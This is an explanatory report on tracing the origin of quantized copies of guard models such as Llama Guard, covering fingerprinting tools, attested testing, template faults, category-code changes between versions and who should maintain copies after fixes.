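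When test prompts are private, outsiders can't repeat the test. An attested result would let them confirm that two guard models had faced the same prompts, but they would still have to trust the auditor to choose good prompts and label them correctly.

In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the protected environment can also quantize a model and sign a statement that the quantized file came from the original, identifying each by its hash. A deployer could then trace a guard copy to the developer's weights without repeating the conversion, so differences between compilers would no longer affect the check.

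Cost is the main practical obstacle. The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as Llama Guard 3 8B, at 1.84 tokens a second. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without protection and $0.12 for the 16-bit model on a graphics card. At the prototype's speed and price, the earlier example of an 8,400-prompt guard test would take three weeks on one machine and cost about $200. The real figures should be much lower, because a guard mostly reads text, which is faster than generating it. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to about five times that of ordinary computing if the protected environment includes a graphics card.

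Users also have to trust the company that makes the protected hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack such systems. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would reduce dependence on any one maker.

An attested score also applies only to the template and settings used in the test. If Ollama replaces the template after the deployer downloads the file, the file's hash still matches but the guard may behave differently. For hosted models, Schnabl and colleagues propose running the live service in protected hardware too, with a signed statement for each answer. A deployer who runs a guard locally would still need to send a few known unsafe messages through the finished system.

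## The case for measuring a model's origin from its weights and outputs

Most copies of guard models have no signed record, and an uploader's account of a model can be false. The networking company Cisco notes that a developer can modify someone else's model and present it as trained from scratch. Some researchers therefore want to establish a model's ancestry by comparing its weights or outputs with those of another model. This comparison doesn't require the uploader's help and works on files that are years old.

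### How modelDNA compares weights

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool, released in July 2026, that searches for a model's parent without downloading the whole model. The tool reads the file's header to locate each weight matrix, then downloads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each one, or about 3% of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A fixed rule chooses the positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples the same places in any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 MB of downloads, compared with 15 GB for the full model.

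Before comparing a GGUF copy, the tool must convert its quantized weights back to ordinary numbers, which still contain the rounding errors. In Llama-type models, the GGUF converter also rearranges the rows of two attention matrices (attention relates tokens to each other), so the tool must restore their original order. Without this reordering, it would compare many weights with the wrong counterparts.

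It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two samples, *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²).

The score is 1 if the samples are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.998 against its 16-bit parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Rounding explains why the first score is slightly below 1. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the weights and their typical size is *r* times that of the weights, the cosine is 1/√(1 + *r*²). A score of 0.998 therefore implies rounding errors about 6% the size of the weights.

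The tool combines the cosine with three other measures: how widely the weights vary in each layer, the values of some small vectors that it reads in full, and the largest singular values of the matrices (a summary of their overall structure). A formula turns the four measures into a probability. If one is unavailable, the tool substitutes its average for unrelated models, so missing data can't create a match.

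modelDNA reports a match only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it reports that the models may belong to the same family but that the evidence doesn't settle the question. It also declares a tie when two related candidates come within 0.03 of each other, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent. They scored 13 of them, and the tool ranked the right parent first every time. It also produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The tool gave true parents a probability of at least 0.94 and wrong ones at most 0.66.

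These results are good, but the test was small. With 13 successes out of 13, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 21%, and with no errors in 107 comparisons, the false-match rate could be as high as about 3%. Even these limits assume that the comparisons are independent, but many of the pairs share models.

The tool did not identify a parent for the other two models. One had 48 layers and its parent had 32, so the tool found no match. The other was a 4-bit GPTQ copy. The tool can't unpack GPTQ or AWQ weights, so it abstained, although it still ranked the right parent first on the remaining evidence. The same limits would apply to some guard copies. AMAImedia's copy of Qwen3Guard uses AWQ, and Meta's INT4 guard has fewer layers than the ordinary Llama Guard 3 1B.

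### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco released a similar tool in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). It can compare two models or search a database for a model's likely parent. It first checks the architecture settings, such as the number and size of the layers, then checks the weights if the settings are inconclusive.

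The weight comparison has five parts. One compares the relationships between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, and another compares the embeddings' sizes. The other three compare the normalisation layers (small layers that keep values in a workable range), the overall size of the weights at each depth, and a sample of the weights themselves. The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because many independently trained models use the same tokenizer.

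Cisco tested its *Model Provenance Kit* on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, and the kit misclassified four pairs. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers or rebuilding the vocabulary. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy. However, its documentation describes using a 111-pair benchmark to decide how much each part of the score should count. If this was the same benchmark, the kit's accuracy on new pairs is probably lower.

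### Telling a guard from other fine-tunes of the same model

A deployer checking the origin of a guard model needs to identify the specific fine-tune as well as the model family. Llama Guard 3 8B is a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, and so are thousands of chat models. The check has to show whether a file is a copy of the guard or of one of the others.

Cisco's kit can be misleading because its scoring rules return "Confirmed Match" for any two models with the same architecture settings, whatever their weights. Llama Guard 3 and an uncensored chat model made from Llama 3.1 8B could easily get this result. The kit's separate weight score is a better guide for the deployer.

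Weight scores can also be hard to interpret, because fine-tuning may change a model less than rounding its weights does. In Bin Adil and Aamir's benchmark, one fine-tune of Llama 2 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, which implies that training changed the weights by only about 2% of their typical size. The tool labelled this fine-tune a quantized copy. It also tends to label 4-bit quantized copies as fine-tunes, with a note that they could be either.

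Suppose Llama Guard 3 also differs from Llama 3.1 8B by 2%, and that 4-bit rounding adds an error of 6%. A 4-bit copy of the guard would then have a cosine similarity of 0.9982 with the original guard and 0.9980 with the base model. A 4-bit copy of a different fine-tune of the base model would score 0.9978 against the guard, so all three comparisons would look like a match.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) developed a more sensitive measure in *Who Built This Model?*. It checks how well the worst-matching of the 256 strongest directions in each weight matrix line up between two models. Earlier methods gave scores of at least 0.997 when comparing Llama 3.1 8B with each of five fine-tunes. The new measure gave 0.814 for Meta's own chat version, 0.976 for a model trained on 5,200 examples and 0.889 for one trained on 52,000.

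This score shows how far a model has moved from its base, but not in which direction. Two unrelated fine-tunes could have the same score, and compression also affects it. To identify a guard model, a tester has to compare the file with the guard model itself.

One promising method comes from another function of modelDNA, which estimates the proportions in which someone merged several models. In one test, it recovered published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 to within 0.011. The same calculation could identify a guard. Write *B* for the sampled weights of Llama 3.1 8B, *G* for those of Llama Guard 3 and *C* for those of the unknown copy. Then

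β = (*C* − *B*)·(*G* − *B*) / |*G* − *B*|²

measures how much of the guard's own training is present in the copy, where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. A copy of the guard should give a β near 1. A copy of the base model should give a β near 0, and so should most other fine-tunes, because separate training runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. With the figures above and half a million sampled weights, rounding would blur β by only about 0.004.

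None of these studies tried this on a guard, and some cases would still be difficult. Bin Adil and Aamir found two fine-tunes whose changes had a correlation of 0.987, so some relatives are almost impossible to separate. A β near 1 wouldn't prove that the guard is unaltered. Someone could train Llama Guard 3 a little further to ignore one hazard category, and the change might be smaller than the rounding error. Probably only a test of the guard's verdicts would reveal it.

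The tools' reference databases probably don't help much with guard models. modelDNA's database covers 37 foundation models and Cisco's covers about 150 base models, and neither developer mentions a guard when describing its database. A search would therefore tend to trace a copy of Llama Guard 3 to Llama 3.1 at best. Both tools can also compare two models that the user names, but for Meta's guards the user first needs access to the gated original. A developer could remove this obstacle by publishing a fingerprint of each guard, which is only about 1.5 MB in modelDNA's format.

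### Comparing outputs instead of weights

A customer of a hosted guard can't inspect its weights, so any measurement of its origin has to use its outputs. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model 250 fixed prompts about facts, code, mathematics and other subjects, and lists the model's 20 most likely next tokens for each prompt. It then calculates the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of tokens they share by the number of distinct tokens across both.

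The overlap between a model and its compressed copy was 0.92 at eight bits and 0.82 to 0.85 at four bits. The highest overlap between two different models, a Qwen base model and its fine-tuned chat version, was 0.81, which was only slightly lower than the overlap for four-bit copies.

Wu, Zhao and Chen also tried to identify the parents of five models that DeepSeek trained from other developers' models. The right parent was always among the top two candidates, but it came first only once. In two cases, the parent's chat version ranked higher. A search for a guard model's source could easily confuse related models in the same way.

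This test is also hard to run on guards. TokenPrint sends its prompts without a chat template, but a hosted guard may add one automatically and return only "safe" or "unsafe". The method can't work with Meta's INT4 guard, which can choose from only 20 output tokens, so the top-20 list would contain the same tokens for every prompt. Testers could instead compare guards' scores on safety prompts, which would also show whether the copy works as a guard.

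*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared weight and output fingerprints on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of these from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from its own. For the weight fingerprints, Cisco's kit compared weights in a catalogue of 184 models. For the output fingerprints, the company VAIL ran fixed text through 1,159 models and compared summaries of their output scores. The study then counted how many of each Nemotron model's closest matches belonged to the Qwen family.

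| Source of the Nemotron model's weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documentation. They differ on the models built from NVIDIA's own weights, whose outputs resemble Qwen's more than expected but whose weights don't. This could be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, but Chang and colleagues can't rule out that differences between the catalogues or methods are responsible.

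Individual models also vary a lot around the averages. At least one Nemotron model built from Qwen weights had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours by output. The study is good evidence that traces of ancestry survive retraining and a change of publisher, but weak evidence that a particular guard's parent can be identified from its outputs.

### Revisions and changes to the template

Weight comparison can distinguish two revisions of a guard only if the developer changed the weights. If Meta retrained a guard slightly, a tester with both revisions could use the β calculation to find which one a copy is closer to, provided the difference was large enough to measure. modelDNA's ordinary search might report a tie.

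A fix that changes only the chat template, like the one-line change to Llama Guard 2, leaves the weights as they were, so comparing weights can't show whether a copy came from the old revision or the new one. TokenPrint wouldn't detect the change either, because it doesn't use the template.

The simplest check is to compare the template in the GGUF file with the template in each revision of the original. This can narrow down which revision was converted, but an uploader may have edited the template or taken it from somewhere else. Revisions that differ only in the model card can't be told apart from the converted weights or template, but that difference doesn't affect the verdicts.

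### Distillation and deliberate disguise

Distillation passes on a model's behaviour but not its weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) trained small language models to imitate others. Their weight-based score averaged 0.002 for these teacher-student pairs, about the same as for unrelated models, while quantized copies scored 0.999.

Whether a distilled model counts as a descendant depends partly on the definition. Thakur and Khoury treat it as unrelated if its training started from fresh weights, while Cisco's definition of provenance includes distillation. Under Cisco's definition, Meta's INT4 guard descends from both the 1B guard and its teacher, the 8B guard. A weight comparison could at best identify the 1B guard as an ancestor. The 8B guard's role is known only because Meta documented it.

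An uploader can also disguise a direct copy by reordering the units inside a layer, along with all their connections. This doesn't affect the model's output, but it moves the weights to new positions, so a comparison like modelDNA's cosine may find almost no similarity. modelDNA also compares singular values, which are less sensitive to reordering, and treats a mismatch between them and the cosine as a warning sign.

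Thakur and Khoury's method cancels the reordering. Suppose one matrix, *W*₁, leads into the hidden units of a layer and another, *W*₂, leads out of them. If *P* is the matrix that reorders the units, the disguised model contains *PW*₁ and *W*₂*P*ᵀ. Multiplying the two gives

(*W*₂*P*ᵀ)(*PW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁,

which is the same product as in the original. The method then removes a pattern that trained networks of this type have in common and compares what remains.

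The score was tested on public fine-tunes of four models with seven or eight billion weights. Shuffling the units changed it by less than one ten-millionth, while an ordinary cosine comparison lost over 93% of its signal. More training can still weaken the evidence. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 extensively on code, scored only 0.336 against its parent. In a small test network, an attacker could push the score down to the level of unrelated models while reducing performance by 1.5%.

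The score is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two models came first. If an uploader claims that a copy of a guard is the original, a tester would need release dates or other records to disprove the claim. For guards on Hugging Face, upload dates will often be enough.

### Reconstructing missing metadata

A less compute-intensive approach uses the small files that accompany the weights. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, trained a program on the names of the settings in models' configuration files and on their Hugging Face tags. The program predicts missing details such as a model's licence, its task and whether someone made it by fine-tuning, quantization or merging. It predicted the task correctly for 91.3% of models and the model type for 97.7%.

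Ajibode and colleagues then filled in missing licences and methods for 167,089 models. This raised the number of family lines in which they could follow how each model was made from 31,795 to 131,788. The filled-in entries are predictions, and their approach starts from known links between parent and child models. It can suggest that a copy of a guard is a quantization, but it can't find a parent that the uploader left out.

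The method may also work poorly for GGUF copies, because it depends on a separate configuration file that a repository of GGUF files doesn't need. A predicted licence is also a poor basis for using a guard, because the developer's actual terms apply even if the prediction is wrong.

### The harm of a false match

A false match can damage someone's reputation. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that one feature of the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same feature in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Their tool now reports such a range with every score and describes a match as statistical consistency, not proof.

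Cisco is similarly cautious. It defines provenance so that doubtful pairs count as unrelated, because a false match can lead to an accusation of breaking a licence. The Hugging Face card for its fingerprint database warns against calling a model a copy based on a score alone. Large searches increase the risk of a false match. If the actual false-match rate were 1%, which modelDNA's benchmark can't rule out, a search of 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 100 false matches.

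A deployer who rejects a genuine copy of a guard loses a few minutes finding another, but accepting the wrong model could leave a product unprotected. The deployer should therefore treat an unresolved result as a failed check, even though it would be unfair to use the same result as evidence that the uploader copied a model.

### Measurement compared with signed records

Measurement is the better option for most copies that already exist. The Llama Guard 3 conversions by legraphista may never get a signed record, but a tester can still compare their weights without reproducing the files exactly. Measurement can also expose a false record, because a β near 0 would contradict an uploader's claim that a file came from the guard.

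For new copies, an uploader can automatically produce a signed record during conversion. The record can contain much more than measurement can recover, including the exact revision and the conversion settings. Measurement can't identify a revision that left no trace in the file.

Records of a model's origin and measurements of it work best together. If a record names Llama Guard 3 at a particular revision, a tester only has to check that claim instead of searching thousands of possible parents. If there is no record, the tester can compare the weights with both the guard and its base model, and check the template separately. Deployers who have identified the guard but not the revision should assume that the copy lacks the latest template fix until they find it in the template's text.

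## Who should repair the copies when the original is fixed

Soon after Meta released Llama Guard 2 in April 2024, a user named MarktHart reported in *Given example code results in S1* that the guard's published example returned "S1", the code for violent crimes, when the right answer was "safe". Meta reproduced the fault and traced it to the way the Hugging Face example built the guard's input. A separate example in Meta's code collection worked correctly.

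Hugging Face staff fixed the fault on 19 April, very probably with the one-line change that pcuenq proposed that day under the title "Update chat template". The change was almost certainly to tokenizer_config.json, where models of that period usually kept the chat template. That file stores the whole template on one line, so a one-line change could be anything from an extra space to a rewritten policy.

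MarktHart also noticed that the example gave the right answer when the model ran in float16, a common 16-bit number format. The faulty input had presumably pushed the guard's scores so close to the threshold that a tiny difference in rounding changed the verdict. A quantized copy with the same template could have given either answer, and a tester using float16 would have found nothing wrong.

### Copies from the first three weeks

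Uploaders had started converting the guard before the fix. The earliest copy with a known date is neopolita's *meta-llama-guard-2-8b-gguf*. Two later copies, from jpodivin and MoMonir, are both named *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*. A fourth, batmac's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-mlx-4bit*, uses MLX, a format for Apple computers.

| Uploader | Date in 2024 | Days before or after the fix | Later changes to the model files |
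|---|---|---|---|
| neopolita | 18 April | 1 before | None by February 2025 |
| jpodivin | 22 April | 3 after | None by February 2025 |
| MoMonir | 28 April | 9 after | Unknown |
| batmac | 6 May | 17 after | None by November 2024 |

neopolita's copy very probably contains the faulty template. The date in the table is that of the model card, and the commit count suggests that neopolita never rebuilt the files. By February 2025 neopolita had made ten commits, which is exactly enough to create the repository and upload each of its nine other files once. One of those files, the 16-bit version, was empty. It was still there ten months later, so it seems that nobody was looking after the repository. People were still using it, though. The card, *GGUF quants for meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B using llama.cpp*, showed 52 downloads in a month in November 2024.

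jpodivin's copy could contain either template. The commit message gives the llama.cpp release, b2710, but not the revision of Meta's files, and jpodivin may have downloaded those files before 19 April. MoMonir's copy has the tag of Hugging Face's free conversion page, which fetches the original when someone requests a conversion, so it probably includes the fix.

Anyone could settle these questions by reading the template in each file's header. The template checker *ggufdoctor* can do this without downloading the whole file. If it has access to Meta's gated original, it can also report that the original's template changed after the copy was published. It labels this finding as information rather than as an error or a warning, so someone who looks only for errors would miss it.

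Converting a model soon after its release makes such faults more likely to end up in copies. neopolita published a copy of Llama Guard 3 on 24 July 2024, one day after Meta released the Llama 3.1 models. Users get a working file sooner, but the uploader copies the original before other people have had time to find its mistakes.

### Why a fix does not reach a copy

A base-model tag links a copy to the original's page but doesn't update the copy. When Meta changes its repository, Hugging Face doesn't convert the model again or replace the uploader's files.

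For a fix to reach users of a copy, the uploader has to notice it, convert the model again and upload the result. The deployer then has to download the new file and restart the guard with it. A company that keeps the file in internal storage or builds it into a larger software package has to replace the file there too.

Users of the original get fixes more easily because Hugging Face's Transformers library normally checks the hub for a newer revision when a program loads a model by name. A deployer who hadn't pinned a revision would therefore have received the Llama Guard 2 fix the next time the program started. This is convenient for a fix, but a bad change would also be loaded before the deployer had tested it.

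### Moving to a newer guard

A deployer with an old copy could replace it with a newer guard instead of waiting for a repair, but replacing Llama Guard 2 with version 3 or 4 changes what some category codes mean. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* page lists 11 categories. In Llama Guard 3, Meta inserted defamation as S5, which raised the code numbers of the next seven categories by one, and added elections at the end. Llama Guard 4 uses the same codes as Llama Guard 3, and S1 to S4 are the same in all three versions.

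| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Specialized advice | Defamation |
| S6 | Privacy | Specialized advice |
| S7 | Intellectual property | Privacy |
| S8 | Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property |
| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
| S10 | Self-harm | Hate |
| S11 | Sexual content | Self-harm |
| S12 | – | Sexual content |
| S13 | – | Elections |
| S14 | – | Code interpreter abuse (not in the 1B guard) |

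Suppose a company runs a medical chatbot behind Llama Guard 2. Its code ignores S5, the category for specialized advice, because the chatbot is supposed to give such advice. If the company switches to Llama Guard 3 without changing the code, the product will ignore defamation, which is S5 in the new version. It will also block ordinary medical answers and log them as privacy violations.

The consequences could be worse for a service that shows a crisis helpline when the guard returns S10. After the switch, it would show the helpline to people who post hateful messages and treat messages about suicide as sexual content. The software would report no error, because S5 to S11 are valid codes in both versions and the first line of the output is still "safe" or "unsafe".

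The reverse mistake is also possible. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page describes a tool built around the 14-category list. If a deployer gave such a tool the output of a Llama Guard 2 copy that used its original prompt, the tool would label specialized advice (S5 in that prompt) as defamation. Codes also differ between developers. S5 means controlled or regulated substances in NVIDIA's guard, which has a similar prompt.

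The safest approach is to store the category's name in the product's code and keep a separate table of category numbers for each guard version. A deployer could also try putting Llama Guard 2's category list into Llama Guard 3's template, since Meta lets users edit the list. But Meta trained Llama Guard 3 with the new numbers, so the deployer would have to test whether it follows the old ones.

Meta calls Llama Guard 4 a "drop-in replacement" for the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3. This is true of the codes, but the two generations mark the start and end of messages differently, so a deployer who builds the input by hand has to change those markers. Llama Guard 4 also needs more memory. Its 12 billion weights take up about 24 GB at 16 bits, compared with 16 GB for the 8B guard. Someone who chose a small copy of the old guard to save memory may need a small copy of Llama Guard 4 too.

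A new guard also needs a new threshold and a new test. Some of its verdicts will change by design. For example, Llama Guard 3 classifies a false claim about a voting date under elections, a category that Llama Guard 2 lacks.

### Meta's upkeep of Llama Guard in 2026

Meta still distributes Llama Guard but shows little sign of actively developing it. The latest version Meta lists is Llama Guard 4, released on 29 April 2025 according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Meta's developer documentation still included it in August 2026.

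Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the first of a new family of models in April 2026, and *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed in October with a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's attention seems to have moved to Muse, so deployers shouldn't count on further fixes to Llama Guard, though Meta may still correct a serious fault that someone reports in the older guards.

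People keep using old guard models long after newer ones appear. In January 2026, Featherless AI still offered Llama Guard 2 as a hosted model, in an 8-bit format, on its *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* page. By then the model was 21 months old and Meta had released two newer generations.

### How often models change or disappear

Chen and colleagues tracked changes on Hugging Face over 17 weekly snapshots, from 12 March to 2 July 2025. They counted a model as updated if its files had changed after the first upload and the commit's title contained a word such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix". Changes to the model card alone didn't count. By this definition, 145,445 models, or 8.0%, received an update.

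The table divides their update counts by the number of models of each kind on the hub in June 2025. A model can be both a parent and a derived model.

| Kind of model | Models | Updated | Share updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of another model | 49,648 | 13,666 | 27.5% |
| Merged | 12,799 | 1,109 | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 427,475 | 30,872 | 7.2% |
| Quantized | 100,564 | 5,704 | 5.7% |

Parent models were about five times as likely to change as quantized copies. One would expect this if most uploaders convert a model once and don't update the copy afterwards. However, the figures don't show how many copies fell behind their own parents, and many of the parents' updates probably had no effect on behaviour.

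The count may also miss some rebuilt copies. All of neopolita's commits have automatic titles such as "Upload README.md with huggingface_hub", which contain none of the three example words. If neopolita had replaced a faulty file with the same tool, the study might not have counted the replacement as an update. The true share for quantized models could therefore be noticeably higher than 5.7%.

Few publishers tell users about newer versions. Hugging Face has an optional field for naming a model's successor, but Chen and colleagues found that only 1,899 repositories, about 0.1% of the hub, use it. They conclude that users have trouble finding out whether a newer version exists.

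Deletion makes repairs even harder. In an average week, publishers deleted 6,190 models, including 127 that were parents of others. These deletions left 528 descendants untraceable, or about 27,000 a year at that rate. Unless someone kept a copy of the deleted original, nobody can convert a corrected version from it or check what its template contained. Chen and colleagues advise developers to store important parent models locally if the licence allows it.

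### How people respond to a known flaw

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. About one in seven in each group used a tool for this, and they complained that the tools were unreliable.

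The survey also asked what people do when they suspect a flaw in a parent model. Both groups relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on tracing which models descended from the faulty one. One publisher's answer was to "run targeted evaluations on my model". A user described containing the problem, evaluating it and switching to another model if necessary.

Testing is a sensible response for guards, since deployers can test a copy's verdicts even if nobody knows where the copy came from. But they have to know there is a fault to test for, and a deployer who never heard about MarktHart's report would have no particular reason to check an old copy for false S1 verdicts.

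Respondents chose their three main worries from a list of risks. Eleven publishers (22.0%) and nine users (9.5%) chose dependence on unmaintained parent models. Users may worry less about upkeep than publishers do, but the difference could be chance, because these numbers are small and the survey compared 11 risks. Only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users took part, and those who did may care more about these problems than most.

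In a much larger study, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that had security warnings in Protect AI's public database. They found references to 3,757 of these models in 5,040 GitHub repositories. They then examined recurring patterns in 1,156 files that use the models and found no sign that the code checked a model's origin or made it safer to load.

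One flagged model, a small text classifier, had 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which had switched to a safer file format. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the warnings stay on the model's page while the risk spreads through code, descendants and applications.

The study covers files that could be unsafe to load or run, such as those that might execute hidden code, not guards that give wrong verdicts. It also somewhat overstates careless use, because the most referenced model is one Hugging Face made for automated tests, and some references may be older than the warnings. Still, an official scanner and a public database warned people about these models. A corrected guard template is usually announced only in a commit title, so there is little reason to expect news of the fix to reach more people.

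### Advisories and recalls for software packages

Software registries have better ways to spread such news. npm, the main JavaScript registry, can check a project's installed packages against a database of security advisories and warn the developer about affected versions. On PyPI, the Python registry, a publisher can "yank" a faulty release. Installers then skip it unless someone requests that exact version, so new users avoid the fault and existing projects keep working.

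These systems depend on version numbers and on a list of what each project has installed. Most guard copies have no version number, and a product that uses a GGUF file may have no list that includes it. A converted guard is more like library source code that a programmer has pasted into another project than like an ordinary package. The pasted code no longer appears under the library's name, so the automatic check misses it.

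Chen and colleagues propose a database of model faults, similar to the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, that would send automatic alerts. For a template fault, the entry could include the faulty text itself. A program could then search the headers of GGUF files for that text and find copies even if they don't name a parent. A fault in the weights would be harder to search for, because every quantization changes them.

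Removing a faulty file can do more harm than leaving it. In 2016, a programmer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package, from npm, and thousands of projects that depended on it stopped building. npm restored the package and later restricted such removals. If a hub deleted a faulty guard copy, servers that download it at startup would have no guard. A product that treats a missing verdict as approval would then be less safe than it was with a guard that occasionally returned a false S1.

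Chen and colleagues also suggest that hubs offer fixed snapshots of a model and everything it depends on, so that a deletion or silent change can't break a product. Snapshots would make test results easier to reproduce, but they would also keep a faulty template in place until the deployer switched to a newer snapshot.

### Duties under European law

European law places few maintenance duties on someone who only converts a guard model. The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

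Quantization falls far below that limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, this took about 7 × 10²³ operations, so the limit would be about 2.4 × 10²³. A plain conversion involves no training. Even if calibration counted as training, running 4,000 examples of 500 tokens through the model would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a ten-millionth of the limit. A guard may also be too specialised to count as a general-purpose model.

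The Act exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption does not cover frontier models. An 8B guard is far below that level, although restrictions in Llama's licence might prevent the guard from counting as open.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software, is more relevant to upkeep. It covers products supplied commercially, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, including those in components made by others. They must also report any vulnerability they find in a component to whoever maintains that component.

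A volunteer who publishes a GGUF file and earns nothing from it is outside this law, and hosting files on an open repository doesn't by itself make a hub responsible for them. A company that sells a product containing the copy is the manufacturer of that product. Companies that redistribute converted guards are harder to classify, but they could have a manufacturer's duties if the files are part of a paid offering. Organisations that only support open-source software have lighter duties.

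It is also uncertain whether a wrong verdict counts as a vulnerability, which the law defines as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A guard that stops detecting prompt injections fits this definition fairly well, but one that labels a harmless message as a violent crime probably doesn't.

### What the developer can do

The developer is in the best position to announce a fix, because it knows what changed and whether the change affects verdicts. A useful notice would identify the faulty revisions, show the old and new template text, and include a few prompts whose verdicts should change. Meta seems to have announced the Llama Guard 2 fix publicly in a discussion thread reply and a commit title. An uploader who had already converted the model would have had to go back and look for them.

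Developers can also make faulty copies less likely. For example, the template change that mrutkows proposed for IBM's guard would spare uploaders from repairing the template. Publishing official GGUF files, as IBM does, helps more because the developer can update them together with the original.

Critics of a wider duty point out that the developer didn't make the copies, can't edit them and often can't find them. If Meta were responsible for every file made from Llama Guard, it would have a strong reason to stop publishing the weights. It seems fair to expect the developer to post a clear notice and perhaps publish official conversions, but not to repair other people's uploads. Even a notice requires the developer to still be monitoring the model, which is uncertain for a guard as old as Llama Guard 2.

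### What the uploader can do

Only the uploader can replace a faulty file on the page where people already download it, and one rebuild helps everyone who comes there afterwards. The uploader may also be the only person who knows how the copy was made, so an outsider who tried to repair it might introduce other changes.

A small fix can take a lot of work. jpodivin's repository holds 15 versions of Llama Guard 2, totalling about 89 GB. Correcting one line of the template would mean changing and uploading all 15 files, even though the weights would stay the same. An uploader who had converted 1,000 different models would also have about 16 originals with a first update to check each week, if those originals changed as often as the ones in Chen and colleagues' data.

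Most of these uploaders are volunteers, and many would probably stop if they had a duty to maintain every file indefinitely. A duty to tell users whether the files are maintained is easier to defend. An uploader could write on the card that the files date from 18 April 2024 and won't be updated, or add a warning after learning of a fault, as geoffmunn did for a guard that llama.cpp couldn't run properly. A company that makes conversions to attract customers has less excuse for leaving known faults unfixed.

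Uploaders who do rebuild a file should give it a new version number, so that nobody applies old test results to it.

### What the hub can do

Hugging Face can see the original, many of its copies and when they changed. It already reads the templates in GGUF files to prepare them for Ollama, so it could also compare them with the original's and show a notice such as "the original's template changed after this upload". One program could do this for thousands of copies, while the uploaders would each have to check their own.

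Chen and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face require a checksum of the parent model whenever someone publishes or updates a derived model. The checksum would show which version of the parent the uploader used, so the hub could detect an outdated copy without guessing from dates. The survey suggests users would welcome such information, since disclosure of parent models was among their three most preferred measures.

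An automatic notice would produce some false alarms, because uploaders sometimes change a template on purpose, for instance to make it work in other software. The program couldn't tell whether a difference affected the guard's verdicts. Finding untagged copies would require searching by template text or weights, and the hub can't reach files already downloaded or copies on other hubs. These limits are good reasons to word the notice carefully and not to remove files automatically, but showing a notice still seems better than showing nothing.

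### What the deployer can do

Deployers decide which guard to run, and only they can change it in the product. They also know which verdicts matter to them. A false S1 might be a small annoyance in a writing tool but a serious problem in a service that reports violent threats to the police.

Many deployers don't know that they have a copy, or which revision it came from. It is unrealistic to expect a small company to follow the commit history of every model it uses if nobody publishes clear notices. Larger companies have less reason to complain, because recording the original, the file's hash and the template takes minutes, and the guard tests described earlier are easy to repeat.

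A deployer can fix a template fault without waiting for the uploader, because llama.cpp's server can load a template from a separate file instead of the one inside the GGUF file. Someone running neopolita's copy could take the corrected template from Meta's page, start the server with it and rerun MarktHart's example to see whether the guard now returns "safe". That example gave the right answer in float16 even before the fix, so the deployer should also run a larger set of harmless prompts.
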